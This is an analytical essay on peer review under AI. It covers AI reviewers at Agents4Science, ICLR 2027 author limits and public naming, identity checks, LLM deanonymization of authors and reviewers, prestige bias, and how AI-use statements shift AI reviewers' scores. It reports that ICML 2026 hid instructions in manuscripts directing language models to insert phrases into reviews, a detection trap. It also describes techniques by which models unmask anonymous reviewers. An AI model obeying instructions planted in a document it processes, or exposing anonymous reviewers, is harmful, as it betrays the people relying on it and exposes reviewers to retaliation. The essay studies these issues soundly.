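The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each rated the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48, taking both kinds of review into account.

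This cut the number of human reviews to about a tenth of the 759 that three human reviewers per paper would have required. But the AI reviewers' scores varied widely, averaging 2.3 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.2 for Gemini. On the papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the human ones by 2.73 points on average, against 0.91 for GPT-5. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. A paper could reach the human stage with a top score from Gemini and only 3 from each of the other two models. No person reviewed the 174 papers below the cut-off, so nobody knows how many of them were good.

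The organisers' software searched the web for every cited work and found at least one suspicious reference in about 56% of the submissions. Some of these may have been real works that the search missed, but authors also reported that models had invented many references. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result still supports the chairs' point about the work these papers create, because somebody had to check the references and many authors evidently hadn't.

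Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to involve more human work. They may be right, but 14.9% is about seven papers, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

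In Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems* (2025), Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called such a conference "at best, an amusing curiosity". Agents4Science was more useful than that as an experiment, because it produced public papers, reviews and reports of AI use that other researchers can study. But it can only partly relieve ordinary venues, because authors who want the prestige of NeurIPS have little reason to go elsewhere, and those willing to conceal their AI use can still submit there. Agents4Science also let authors send the same paper to other venues, so it didn't necessarily spare their reviewers any work.

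Munger's journal is trying a special issue that doesn't separate papers by who wrote them. It allows and even assumes AI use at every stage, but authors must verify and approve everything, and the prose must be good. Manuscripts are due in mid-January 2027.

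## The view that authors should be anonymous to reviewers but answerable to everyone else

Munger's special issue lets authors use AI as long as they answer for the result. The program chairs of ICLR 2027 expect much the same, and they rely on authors' names to enforce it. ICLR uses the names to limit how many papers each person may submit, and publishes the names after the decisions, even on rejected papers.

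ICLR has published authors' names for as long as it has used open reviewing, but its chairs are now citing AI as a reason to do so. Their reasoning seems to be that polished text no longer shows that anybody cared about the work, while a willingness to be publicly named on it still might. At NeurIPS, by contrast, a rejected paper's authors stay unnamed unless they opt in within two weeks of the decision.

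ICLR's openness also lets outsiders help check papers and reviews. When AI-generated ones turned up in the 2026 round, ICLR (2025) thanked the community for finding some of the problems and said the public reviews and discussions had made this possible.

This also harms people who write sound papers. Reviewers reject plenty of good work, and at ICLR the rejection stays online under the authors' names. It makes up a larger share of a student's record than of a professor's longer one. If the authors resubmit the paper to another double-blind venue, a reviewer there can find the old version and see who wrote it.

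### Limits that depend on knowing the authors

An author may appear on at most 20 submissions to ICLR 2027, and at most one of these may have no author qualified to review. To qualify, a person needs at least one paper accepted at any of 25 conferences and journals that ICLR lists, mostly in machine learning, language processing, computer vision and robotics. If a paper has a qualified author, at least one of its authors must register to review three or more other submissions. Papers without one add to the reviewing load but supply no reviewers. The ICLR rules for 2026 exempted these papers from the reviewing requirement and encouraged newcomers to submit.

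ICLR flags authors who exceed a limit when they submit their abstracts. If they are still over a limit when full papers are due, the organisers desk-reject excess papers at random until everyone complies, so authors have good reason to choose their best work themselves. In the ICLR call for papers, the abstract deadline is 18 September 2026 and the full-paper deadline is 25 September, both later than in the author guidelines.

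The chairs defend the one-paper limit with figures from 2026, when about 20% of submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the ones that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the list. If the rate for papers with a listed author were 32%, for example, ICLR would have accepted only about 12% of the papers without one, counting those it desk-rejected.

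These figures are a little rough, because they are based on who served as a reviewer, whereas the new limit depends on who has the publications to qualify. They also don't quite fit ICLR's other statistics. A fifth of the 19,525 valid submissions is about 3,900, and a quarter of that is more than 900, but the ICLR retrospective lists only 779 desk rejections in all. The chairs may have included papers that failed a formatting check before the official count. The gap in acceptance rates is large enough that this hardly matters for their argument.

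It is less clear how much the limits can achieve. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer had authors who submitted several such papers. Removing them all would have reduced total submissions by only 8%, though the chairs expected that share to be much higher in 2027. The 20-paper limit affects even fewer people, since under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high to protect junior researchers, who can't always control how many papers the head of their group joins.

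Submissions to ICLR rose steeply despite the prospect of publicity under its rules. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, shared a table by Denny Zhou that lists 55,972 submissions for ICLR 2027, nearly three times the 2026 figure and more than in all earlier years combined. Submissions to NeurIPS, which doesn't name rejected papers' authors unless they ask, grew from around 20,000 to around 40,000, according to *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026). Nobody knows how many papers ICLR would have received without its rules.

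ICML, another large machine learning conference, used names differently in 2026, treating all of an author's submissions as prior work for one another to discourage people from spreading one idea over many similar papers. The rule targets repetition directly and doesn't penalise a productive group whose papers are about different things.

### Newcomers and borrowed names

Anonymous review was supposed to protect people without a famous name, but the one-paper limit applies only to people without a listed publication. A student with three good papers and no established co-author can submit only one, while a well-known professor can submit 20. A biologist with thirty years of publications in biology journals also counts as a newcomer. The chairs admit that the rule may constrain such researchers, as well as junior authors with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly.

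The chairs reply that they aren't trying to screen people by their credentials. Many papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent, and ICLR accepted them. A newcomer's first paper gets the same anonymous review as anyone else's, and that review should be better if reviewers have fewer poor papers to read. This argument is persuasive for someone with one paper to submit, but a student with three still loses two chances because of how other newcomers' papers did. Double-blind review normally stops people from judging a paper by the group its author belongs to.

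Other venues restrict authors without singling out newcomers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) introduced annual quotas per author in June 2026. According to Jessica Hullman, the time it took to receive 500 submissions had fallen from about 60 days to 19. The public administration journal JPART allows each author three submissions a year, or two if it desk-rejects both. JPART's rule seems fairer than ICLR's, because authors lose their third submission only when their own papers are desk-rejected. An annual conference would find it hard to copy, because everyone submits at once and the organisers have no earlier decisions from that year to use.

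The one-paper limit also makes a qualified co-author valuable. Suppose three students without publications have written five papers together. On their own they can submit only one, but if a researcher with a single past ICLR paper lends their name to all five, the students can submit them all. The researcher must then review at least six papers, because ICLR requires this of anyone on three or more submissions. As written, the rule sets the same minimum for someone on 20.

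The chairs acknowledge this incentive for "gift authorships", in which people are named as authors of work they didn't contribute to. They watch for such arrangements, ask researchers to report them and trust senior colleagues to refuse them. Publishing the names should help somewhat, since a person who appears on 20 unrelated papers, most of them rejected, will look foolish. But outsiders can rarely tell a gift from a real contribution, and they are used to seeing the heads of large groups on many papers.

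### Authors whom publicity does not deter

Publicity deters only people who expect it to harm them. A student who hopes for an academic career has reason to worry about a bad paper that anyone can look up, but someone who needs one publication for a job application may not care about the rejected ones, since few employers will search for them. Authors' names also appear only after reviewers have spent time on the paper.

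*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers with notes about missing or provisional material, all submitted to ICLR 2027, which names everyone who submits. In about half, the authors describe some numbers as simulated, hypothetical or otherwise provisional in their own captions or notes. One caption reads "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Other papers have "TBD" in place of findings, in one case in the abstract.

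Shah doesn't conclude that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive, and a few of the 20 are ambiguous. They are also a tiny fraction of the 56,000 submissions. He found them with an automated search and checked the results by hand. Without a similar search at a venue that keeps rejected authors anonymous, it's impossible to say whether publicity reduces the number of such papers. It evidently doesn't eliminate them, since Shah found more than a dozen others on a public preprint server, where authors' names are visible from the first day. One abstract there reports a success rate of 100%, taken from a table whose caption describes the results as planned, not measured.

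A venue can also hold authors to account before review. In the August trial, Shah questioned authors about papers due for desk rejection. The authors ranged from undergraduates to university teachers, as 机器之心 reported, and most of the papers had a single author. TMLR now plans to make such interviews routine. Its editors-in-chief announce in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that from January 2027 some authors will have to take one before their paper goes to full review. An automated system will conduct the interviews, because the editors couldn't talk to so many people themselves.

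This addresses both weaknesses of publicity, because it works on authors who have no reputation to lose and it spares the reviewers. It also doesn't require reviewers to learn who the authors are. But the system will have to stop authors from passing its questions to a language model, and some people who know their paper well will still do badly in an interview.

At the same time, TMLR will relax its rules on hiding authors' names. It will expect more ambitious projects and encourage authors to submit interactive material or working systems that the public can use, which are hard to show without revealing who built them. All authors will also have to explain how the paper fits their wider research plans, and TMLR will publish the explanation once it reveals their names. If reviewers recognise the team behind a public system, famous teams may regain the advantage that blinding was meant to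 remove.

### Checking that the authors exist

Naming authors and limiting how many papers they submit both depend on each name belonging to one real person. Journals have traditionally asked for only an email address as proof of identity. Anyone can create many of these for free, and paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research papers, exploit this. Publishers began working on this problem before current AI agents existed. In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), the trade association STM described how fraudsters use false identities. It proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025.

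Under the digital identity framework, a publisher first assesses how much risk it faces, then offers researchers several ways to show who they are, judges how far it can trust the evidence and acts accordingly. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends logins through a researcher's institution and "trust markers" in ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. A university can, for example, add a trust marker confirming that somebody works for it. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) explains that the checks would cover reviewers and editors as well as authors.

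Lloyd (2026), in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, suggests that journals start with simple measures, such as emailing authors a code, encouraging them to use an institutional address, and confirming their affiliation. Journals could also check publication histories, because false identities tend to have no history or an implausibly long one. A determined individual could get past most of these checks, but Lloyd argues that paper mills depend on cheap automation, so even small costs can make them unprofitable. Lloyd has an interest in the idea, since he belongs to the STM group behind the framework and runs a company that sells identity services, but his economic argument is plausible.

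In April 2026, most editorial systems still accepted a personal email address, and few carried out further checks. In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, a set of slides about the framework, Northover stresses that each publisher decides whether to adopt it. OpenReview, which ICLR and NeurIPS use, already checks a little more. It activates a new profile automatically if the person has an institutional email address. Otherwise, moderators must approve the profile, which may take up to two weeks. This makes it harder to get around the one-paper limit by opening several accounts.

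Newcomers again have the most trouble, because an independent researcher has no institutional address and a student has no publication history. Lloyd and STM both want publishers to offer these people other ways to prove who they are, but some, such as checking government documents, still need testing. Even a perfect identity check would establish only that the author exists, so the SODA authors who had never read their own paper would presumably have passed.

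### Signed reviews and smaller conferences

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, would go further by letting reviewers see the authors' names. In May 2026 he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to invent, carry out and write up a study in his own style. It took about an hour. In *Where we're at*, a message to two mailing lists, Togelius (2026) called the result boring but technically fine, and thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at the field's conferences. He proposed removing anonymity so that if someone flooded a conference with papers, everyone would know who did it.

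Togelius made the same demand of reviewers in an earlier essay, which the newsletter Scalene (2026) summarised in March. Reviewers get no recognition for an anonymous review and face no consequences for a bad one, so they have little reason not to let a model write their reviews. He also wants smaller venues, where people know one another and those who do careless work lose their colleagues' respect.

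Some replies on the mailing lists suggest an approach like ICLR's. Peter Mawhorter sent a list of 18 faults in the generated paper and its code, then revealed that he had made up most of them. The real ones included a reference to an article that doesn't exist. He wanted to show how much work it takes to tell which errors an AI-generated paper contains, and he argued that the person who submits the paper should do that work. Anyone who did it properly couldn't submit a hundred papers. Mawhorter suggested capping the number of papers per person and banning authors from the next conference if they invent references or seriously misrepresent their results. Organisers can do both without telling reviewers the authors' names.

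Christian Guckelsberger objected that removing anonymity invites bias against newcomers and bias based on nationality and gender. He added that people can learn to explain an AI-written paper as if they had written it. Daniele Loiacono didn't think anonymity was the main issue, because authors are already responsible for what they submit and organisers have tools to flag abuse. He thought the flood of papers would continue as long as universities reward researchers for how many they publish.

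Signed reviews pose a similar problem for junior researchers. Scalene's editor, Chris Leonard, likes the idea of making reviewers accountable, but writes that in past experiments early-career researchers were the most reluctant to sign criticism of senior colleagues' work. Togelius accepts that an anonymous option would have to remain. Leonard suggests giving credit to reviewers who choose to sign. That seems sensible, but the reviewers most likely to hand their work to a model would probably stay anonymous.

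Venues can also expose bad reviews without exposing the reviewers. ICLR publishes reviews without names, and Poon, in *Beyond disclosure*, notes that *Nature Communications* has published reviewer reports since 2016, *eLife* since 2023 and *Nature* since 2025. Poon, who works for a platform that offers open review, argues that nobody can check a reviewer's statement about AI use if the review is secret. Organisers can punish reviewers privately too. At ICML 2026, they hid instructions in the manuscripts for language models to insert particular phrases into reviews. They found the phrases in 795 reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

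All of this relies on the organisers keeping names secret until the review ends. After identities leaked in 2025, ICLR had to freeze reviewers' discussions and give every paper a new area chair.

Raffel proposes a conference without submissions, whose committee would invite people who have published influential work in the past year or so. Nobody could flood it with papers, and the speakers would have to present their work in person. Hiemstra also favours inviting speakers, and thinks it would give organisers a chance to include more women and more researchers from low-income countries. Whether they did would depend on whom the committee had heard of. Under Raffel's version, a newcomer would first have to publish something influential elsewhere, so ordinary venues would still have to review that work.

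## Does removing the names still hide who wrote a paper?

Withholding authors' names until after the decision protects the review only if reviewers can't learn them earlier, and reviewers have always had ways to do so. Authors post the same paper online under their names, cite their own work or write in a style colleagues recognise, and sometimes the reviewing system leaks their identities. Language models make some of these clues much easier to use, but they can also rewrite a text so that it sounds less like its author.

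### Preprints and self-citations

The easiest way to find out who wrote an anonymous paper is to search for its title. If the authors have posted a preprint, as ICLR allows, the search will show their names.

Preprints can also reveal who wrote a paper to an AI reviewer that has no internet access. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, prepared ten articles from the journal PNAS for an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. All ten were published after the model's training data ended, but it still correctly named who wrote six of them, because the titles and names had entered its training data through preprints, working papers and press coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the papers.

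Self-citations are another old clue. For *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to identify authors from a paper's text and the names in its reference list. They used papers from arXiv, a large preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. In their biggest test, with 2,070 candidate authors who had about a hundred papers each, the network named an author correctly for 73.4% of papers. Its accuracy was 60.5% with only the first 512 words and the references, 54.3% with only the references, and 43.3% with only the references and no self-citations. The other references also help identify authors, presumably because researchers keep citing the same people.

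The conditions favoured the network. Every candidate was prolific, and a real author of the paper was always among them. The researchers also split the papers at random between training and testing, so the network could learn from papers that an author wrote after the one it was tested on. With 5,292 candidates and only 25 papers from each, it was right 56.4% of the time.

In a blog post about this work, Bauersfeld and colleagues advise authors to cite themselves less and to cite more of the lesser-known papers in their field. One reader objected that a study that builds on its authors' earlier work has to cite it, and that citations should support claims and give credit, not confuse an algorithm. The reader is right, and a reviewer also needs those references to see what is new in the paper.

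### Naming an author without a list

The newest models can identify authors without a list of candidates or special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single text, without web access, and asked who wrote it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named a co-author for 46% of 120 language-processing papers that appeared online in October 2026, after its training data ended. It succeeded with 72% of the papers that cited their authors' own work and 42% of the others.

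A model might identify a paper's author from the topic alone. To test this, the researchers took 34 papers that people had apparently written themselves and gave an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, only five keywords for each. When asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, it named an author of 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, it named an author of 53%. With the full text, and when asked who wrote the paper, it named an author of 76%. The sample is small, but the broad topic seems to reveal much less about who wrote a paper than the particular way its authors frame the problem.

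Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, also used only titles and abstracts, but offered five candidate authors for each paper. An older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked the right one 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, were right 11% of the time. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the researchers did worse. Gloire and Mitra describe the model's result as a nearly fourfold improvement over the researchers, but people who scored below chance are an odd baseline.

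The result also depended on who the other four candidates were. When they came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged 1.82 names and included the author in 84% of cases. When they worked on closely related problems, it averaged 2.78 names and included the author in about 51% of cases, compared with about 56% if that many names were picked at random. So given only an abstract, the model could distinguish the author from researchers in unrelated fields but not from those working on closely related problems. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that newer models with the full text can do better.

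A model is better at identifying people when it has seen more of their writing. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 rate its familiarity with each of a large group of conference reviewers, then tested whether it could identify them from their anonymous reviews. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it had rated as very familiar and none of the reviews by people it had rated as completely unfamiliar.

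If the same is true of papers, a reviewer who asks a model about an anonymous paper will often learn the name of a famous author but seldom that of a newcomer. Anonymity would then fail most often for famous authors, where it matters most. In the experiment with Smith and Inoua's manuscript, the clearest effect of showing names was the advantage it gave a Nobel laureate. Even a failed attempt would suggest that the author isn't well known. The model's stated confidence also gives the reviewer a rough guide to when to trust its answer. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more.

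But a reviewer would have to want to identify the author. Anyone willing to cheat could already search for a preprint, which would have worked for all 120 papers in Desai and colleagues' test because they were online under their authors' names. The new threat is to authors who keep their papers offline until the decision, and the test doesn't show how often a model would recognise them. They may be safer if they also publish less. Model refusals offer little protection, since even the two models that refused most often did so for under 2% of the texts.

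Language models that can compare whole collections of texts are a further risk. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matches pseudonymous online profiles belonging to the same person. It found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of its answers correct, whereas the best method without a language model found almost none. These rates probably wouldn't carry over to peer review, because profiles contain much more personal detail than papers.

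### What AI rewriting hides

AI editing, by contrast, can make authors harder to identify because it makes people's writing more alike. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal narratives rewritten by language models showed large changes in vocabulary and in the use of function words such as "the" and "of", which researchers often use to tell authors apart. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) reports tests on blog posts and Enron emails. Rewriting removed most of the signal that software used to recognise the writers, even when the model was told to keep the author's voice. Correcting only the grammar removed far less.

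AI-edited text can still look human-written. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared texts from eight models in five domains. Generated text differed consistently from human writing, mainly in its more varied and less predictable wording, but AI-edited text stayed close to the human original. An AI editor could therefore remove some of an author's habits of style without a reviewer noticing that a model had been involved.

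Disguising an author's writing style does little to hide who wrote a paper, because style isn't the main clue. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognise while keeping the content. On 120 papers, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, a difference of about four papers that could be chance. On a set of private peer reviews, the rate fell from about 41% to 15%. The drop was probably larger for reviews because they mostly discuss someone else's work, while a paper is full of its authors' own ideas, methods and references.

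Papers that a model wrote seem to be much harder to trace. Opus 5.5 named an author of 43% of the 90 papers that the Pangram detector did not label as AI-written, but only 35% of all 120, so it identified an author for only about three of the 30 that Pangram did label. A model that drafts a paper may also choose what to emphasise and whom to cite, which would hide more than rewriting does. But researchers who let AI write their papers may also be less well known, and Opus was asked for a human author, which may have confused it when the text was plainly AI-written. In a fairer test, researchers would write one version of a paper themselves and have a model draft another from their notes.

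On current evidence, AI tools for identifying authors weaken anonymity more than AI editing strengthens it, at least for well-known researchers who write their own papers. A newcomer who has a model draft the text is probably harder to identify than ever.

### Reviewers can lose their anonymity too

Double-blind review also hides reviewers from authors, who might otherwise retaliate for a bad review. Desai and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns reviewers. Desai's co-author Hal Daumé III had access to 15,136 reviews from ICML 2020, a conference he co-chaired. The reviews were never public, so no model can have memorised who wrote them. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000, its rate rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of reviewers.

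An author can also try to identify a reviewer by searching the other submissions, because many conferences require authors to review. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) presents a system that compares an anonymous review with each candidate paper and with its authors' replies to their own reviewers. Wang and Luo tested it on 298 reviews from journals where reviewers sign their names, after removing the signatures. Each review typically had 414 candidate papers. The system ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of the reviews when a cheap language model made the final ranking, and for 56.4% when the more capable GPT-6 Astra did. Random ranking would put it first for 0.5%.

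Light AI editing of the reviews reduced the 34.6% to 22.1%, and heavy paraphrasing reduced it to 20.5%. Wang and Luo attribute the decline to lost style cues, since the information in the content barely changed. But lost style cues can't be the whole explanation, because light editing caused most of the decline while leaving most of the style information in place, by their own measure. A reviewer who has a model polish the text is harder to identify but still far from anonymous.

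These rates would probably be lower at a large conference, where there are thousands of candidate papers and co-authors usually write their replies together. The method works during review only if submissions and reviews are both public by then, as they are at ICLR. A venue can prevent this attack by keeping either one private until the decision, but it then loses the outside scrutiny that ICLR values.

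### The OpenReview leak

On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a flaw in OpenReview that let outsiders obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then someone had copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, which ICLR put at 45% of the conference, and the data was circulating online. The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted comments naming the reviewers on 600 papers.

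Some authors and reviewers apparently tried to collude, and outsiders threatened reviewers or offered them bribes. The flaw had existed since the discussion between authors and reviewers began, about three weeks earlier. ICLR received reports that people might have exploited it from 11 November. The organisers therefore couldn't tell which score changes during the discussion were honest.

They considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. Instead they froze the discussions, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. The new area chairs read the original reviews and the discussion, and could consult two colleagues on difficult cases. An author who had honestly persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the higher score and had to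 hope the new area chair would also find the exchange convincing.

ICLR banned the person who spread the names and desk-rejected papers by community members who had colluded or made threats. In its later retrospective, ICLR reported that reviewers' opinions were related to acceptance much as they had been in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. This offers some reassurance about the decisions as a whole, but it can't show that every affected paper was judged fairly.

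AI played no part in the leak, but the leak matters here because paper limits, conflict checks and the later publication of names all need a database that connects people to papers. The more a venue relies on names to hold authors accountable, the more harm a leak of that database can do. ICLR could restore the old scores, but not the anonymity of people whose names had been exposed.

### When the reviewer is a model

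Names and affiliations may still matter when a model reviews the paper. It has no friends to favour or career to protect, but it has learned from text that associates famous universities with good work. In three audits, researchers gave models identical papers with different affiliations to see whether their ratings changed.

Howell and colleagues paired the ten PNAS articles with 40 invented authors, listing each author at Harvard, at Stanford and at two little-known public universities in the same states. GPT-4o-mini acted as both editor and reviewer. For each question, such as whether to reject the paper, it gave 80,000 answers with a named author and 500 without. When the author was listed at one of the less prestigious universities, the model rated the paper's quality 0.6% lower as reviewer and 1.0% lower as editor. As reviewer, it also recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more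 often, compared with an average rejection rate of 6.7%.

The headline figure in *Prestige over merit* is larger, but it measures the effect of showing any author's name, which reduced the reviewing model's rejection rate by 1.7 points compared with showing none. Even authors at the less prestigious universities seem to have done better when named, though the model was somewhat more lenient towards people at Harvard and Stanford. The penalty for a less prestigious university was also larger for women than for men.

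*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 ICLR 2025 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. The researchers attributed each paper in turn to an author from each of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, then compared the ratings in pairs. Most pairs were ties, but every model favoured the higher-ranked university more often than the lower-ranked one. QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of the papers ICLR had rejected when they were attributed to a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when they were attributed to a lower-ranked one. It rejected 3.2% of the papers ICLR had accepted when the university was highly ranked, and 7.9% when it was lower-ranked. The models also tended to prefer senior researchers to undergraduates, and authors with a hundred major publications to authors with none.

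The researchers also calculated a finer score by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The preference for prestige appeared much more often in these scores. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers a higher whole-number rating under the stronger university in only 4.3% of comparisons, but a higher average score in 68.6%. This shows that a model can favour prestige even when its final rating doesn't change. The percentage is a poor measure of how strong that preference is, because a difference of a hundredth of a point counted as a win.

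The third audit appears to contradict the other two. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 ICLR 2026 submissions without names, with highly ranked institutions, or with invented institutions whose names suggested they were small. He concluded that author identity affected neither the scores nor the models' ability to find errors he had inserted.

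| Audit | Models | Papers | Result for the less prestigious affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 10 published articles | Quality score 0.6% lower as reviewer, 1.0% lower as editor |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Nine models | 252 ICLR 2025 submissions | For accepted papers, higher rating in 1.1% to 9.8% of pairs, against 1.7% to 25.2% for the more prestigious one |
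| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 165 ICLR 2026 submissions | Average score 7.38 instead of 7.44, and 7.08 instead of 7.13 |

Alharbi and Howell and colleagues disagree less than it seems. Alharbi's two models scored the less prestigious versions about 0.8% and 0.7% lower, close to what Howell and colleagues found. Howell's team had far more ratings and could show that such a small difference was unlikely to be chance, while Alharbi treated his as no difference.

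Alharbi's models were also poor at telling good papers from bad ones. Given only the text, they scored every group of papers between 7.0 and 7.2 on average, while human reviewers' averages for the same groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Giving almost every paper about a 7 leaves little room for favouritism. The invented institutions also complicate the comparison, since the name of a university that isn't in a model's training data may not affect its scores.

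The prestige effect in these audits is therefore probably real but small, and it would matter mainly for papers near the acceptance threshold. All three audits used models that are now well out of date, so they don't show how strongly current models respond to a famous name.

Howell and colleagues recommend hiding names from AI reviewers, arguing that this should be more reliable than with people because a model sees only the text the organisers give it. Removing the affiliation line does no harm, but their own model recognised six of ten papers without it, and Fable 5.2 can often recognise authors whose papers it has never seen. Recognising an author may or may not affect a model's rating when nobody has asked it who wrote the paper. The audits can't settle this because they attached invented authors to the papers. Researchers could test it by having a current model rate papers whose authors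 it recognises, then rate them again with the identifying passages altered but the science unchanged, to see whether the ratings fall.

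## Does an AI-use statement change how a paper is judged?

Before scoring a paper, ICLR's reviewers can read how its authors used AI, which might sway them just as authors' names might. If an honest statement lowers the score, the disclosure rule puts authors who follow it at a disadvantage. Researchers have tested this directly on AI reviewers, but for human reviewers there are only related studies, some of which address a different question.

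### One hundred and fifty papers, nine statements

Leysen and colleagues drew 160 ICLR 2027 submissions and kept the 150 whose AI-use sections had room for the longest statement they planned to insert. They wrote nine versions of the section and left the rest of each paper unchanged. One version said the authors had used no generative AI. Four were based on real statements about editing, coding, research help and a research agent. Another said AI tools had done everything, from the ideas to the text. The last three repeated the research-agent statement but named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

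Six AI reviewers then filled in a shortened version of ICLR's review form. Five were language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. The overall rating had six levels, from strong reject (0) to strong accept (10) in steps of 2. Each reviewer rated each of its assigned versions twice. The language models did this in two settings, one in which they gave only the ratings and one in which they wrote a review first. To save money, Sonnet and Argon saw only four of the statements: no AI use, AI editing, an AI research agent and an AI author.

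This produced 23,652 reviews. The versions of a paper differed only in the statement, so any difference in rating beyond a reviewer's usual inconsistency had to come from the statement.

AI help with editing, coding or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. Compared with the no-AI version, the average changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and no confidence interval extended below −0.21. The results differed when AI had a larger role. The table shows the average changes when reviewers gave only ratings. Its last column comes from a simulated conference.

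| AI reviewer | Research agent | AI author | Extra rejections for reporting an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | −0.19 | −0.37 | 18 percentage points |
| Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 | 16 percentage points |
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | −2.42 | 13 percentage points |
| Haiku | −0.13, not significant | −0.45 | At most 4, not significant |
| Flash | −0.14, not significant | −4.12 | At most 4, not significant |
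| Pro | −0.09, not significant | −0.42 | At most 4, not significant |

Every reviewer marked down the AI author, but only Sonnet, Argon and Jev significantly marked down the research agent. All five language models were more lenient towards the agent when they had to write a review first. Flash's penalty for an AI author also shrank, from 4.12 points to 0.51. Perhaps describing a paper's strengths and weaknesses makes the rating depend more on its content, though Leysen and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two settings.

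Naming the agent also affected the ratings. On a finer reading of Jev's answers, the rating fell by 0.73 points when the agent was ChatGPT, 0.32 when it was Claude and 0.31 when it was Gemini. Haiku and Flash, which had not significantly penalised an unnamed agent, did penalise ChatGPT when they gave only ratings. This is awkward for journals such as Elsevier's, which require authors to name the model.

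The no-AI version is a slightly artificial baseline, because none of the real statements reported using no AI. An author who wanted to hide an agent would more plausibly admit to some AI editing. Compared with the editing statement, reporting the agent lowered the score by 0.42 points with Argon and 0.14 with Sonnet, so authors still have an incentive to hide it.

### How a fifth of a point becomes a rejection

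Sonnet's average drop of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 10 came from a small share of the papers. Averaged over its two reviews, Sonnet's rating fell for 20 papers, rose for two and stayed the same for 128. Ratings move in steps of 2, so an average drop of that size is what would result if about one review in ten fell by a whole level and the others stayed the same. Reporting an agent would therefore not have lowered most authors' ratings, but it would have lowered a few by a lot.

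To see how this affects decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the organisers accept the best 27.4% (41 papers), which was ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. Every paper starts with the no-AI statement. One accepted paper at a time then switches to the research-agent statement, while the others keep their ratings. The switched paper is rejected if its new rating is below that of the best rejected paper.

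A second review can also lead to rejection when the statement hasn't changed. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with each accepted paper's other no-AI review, and subtracted the rejections that re-reviewing alone had caused. With Sonnet, the agent statement caused a further 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected, or about seven of the 41. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

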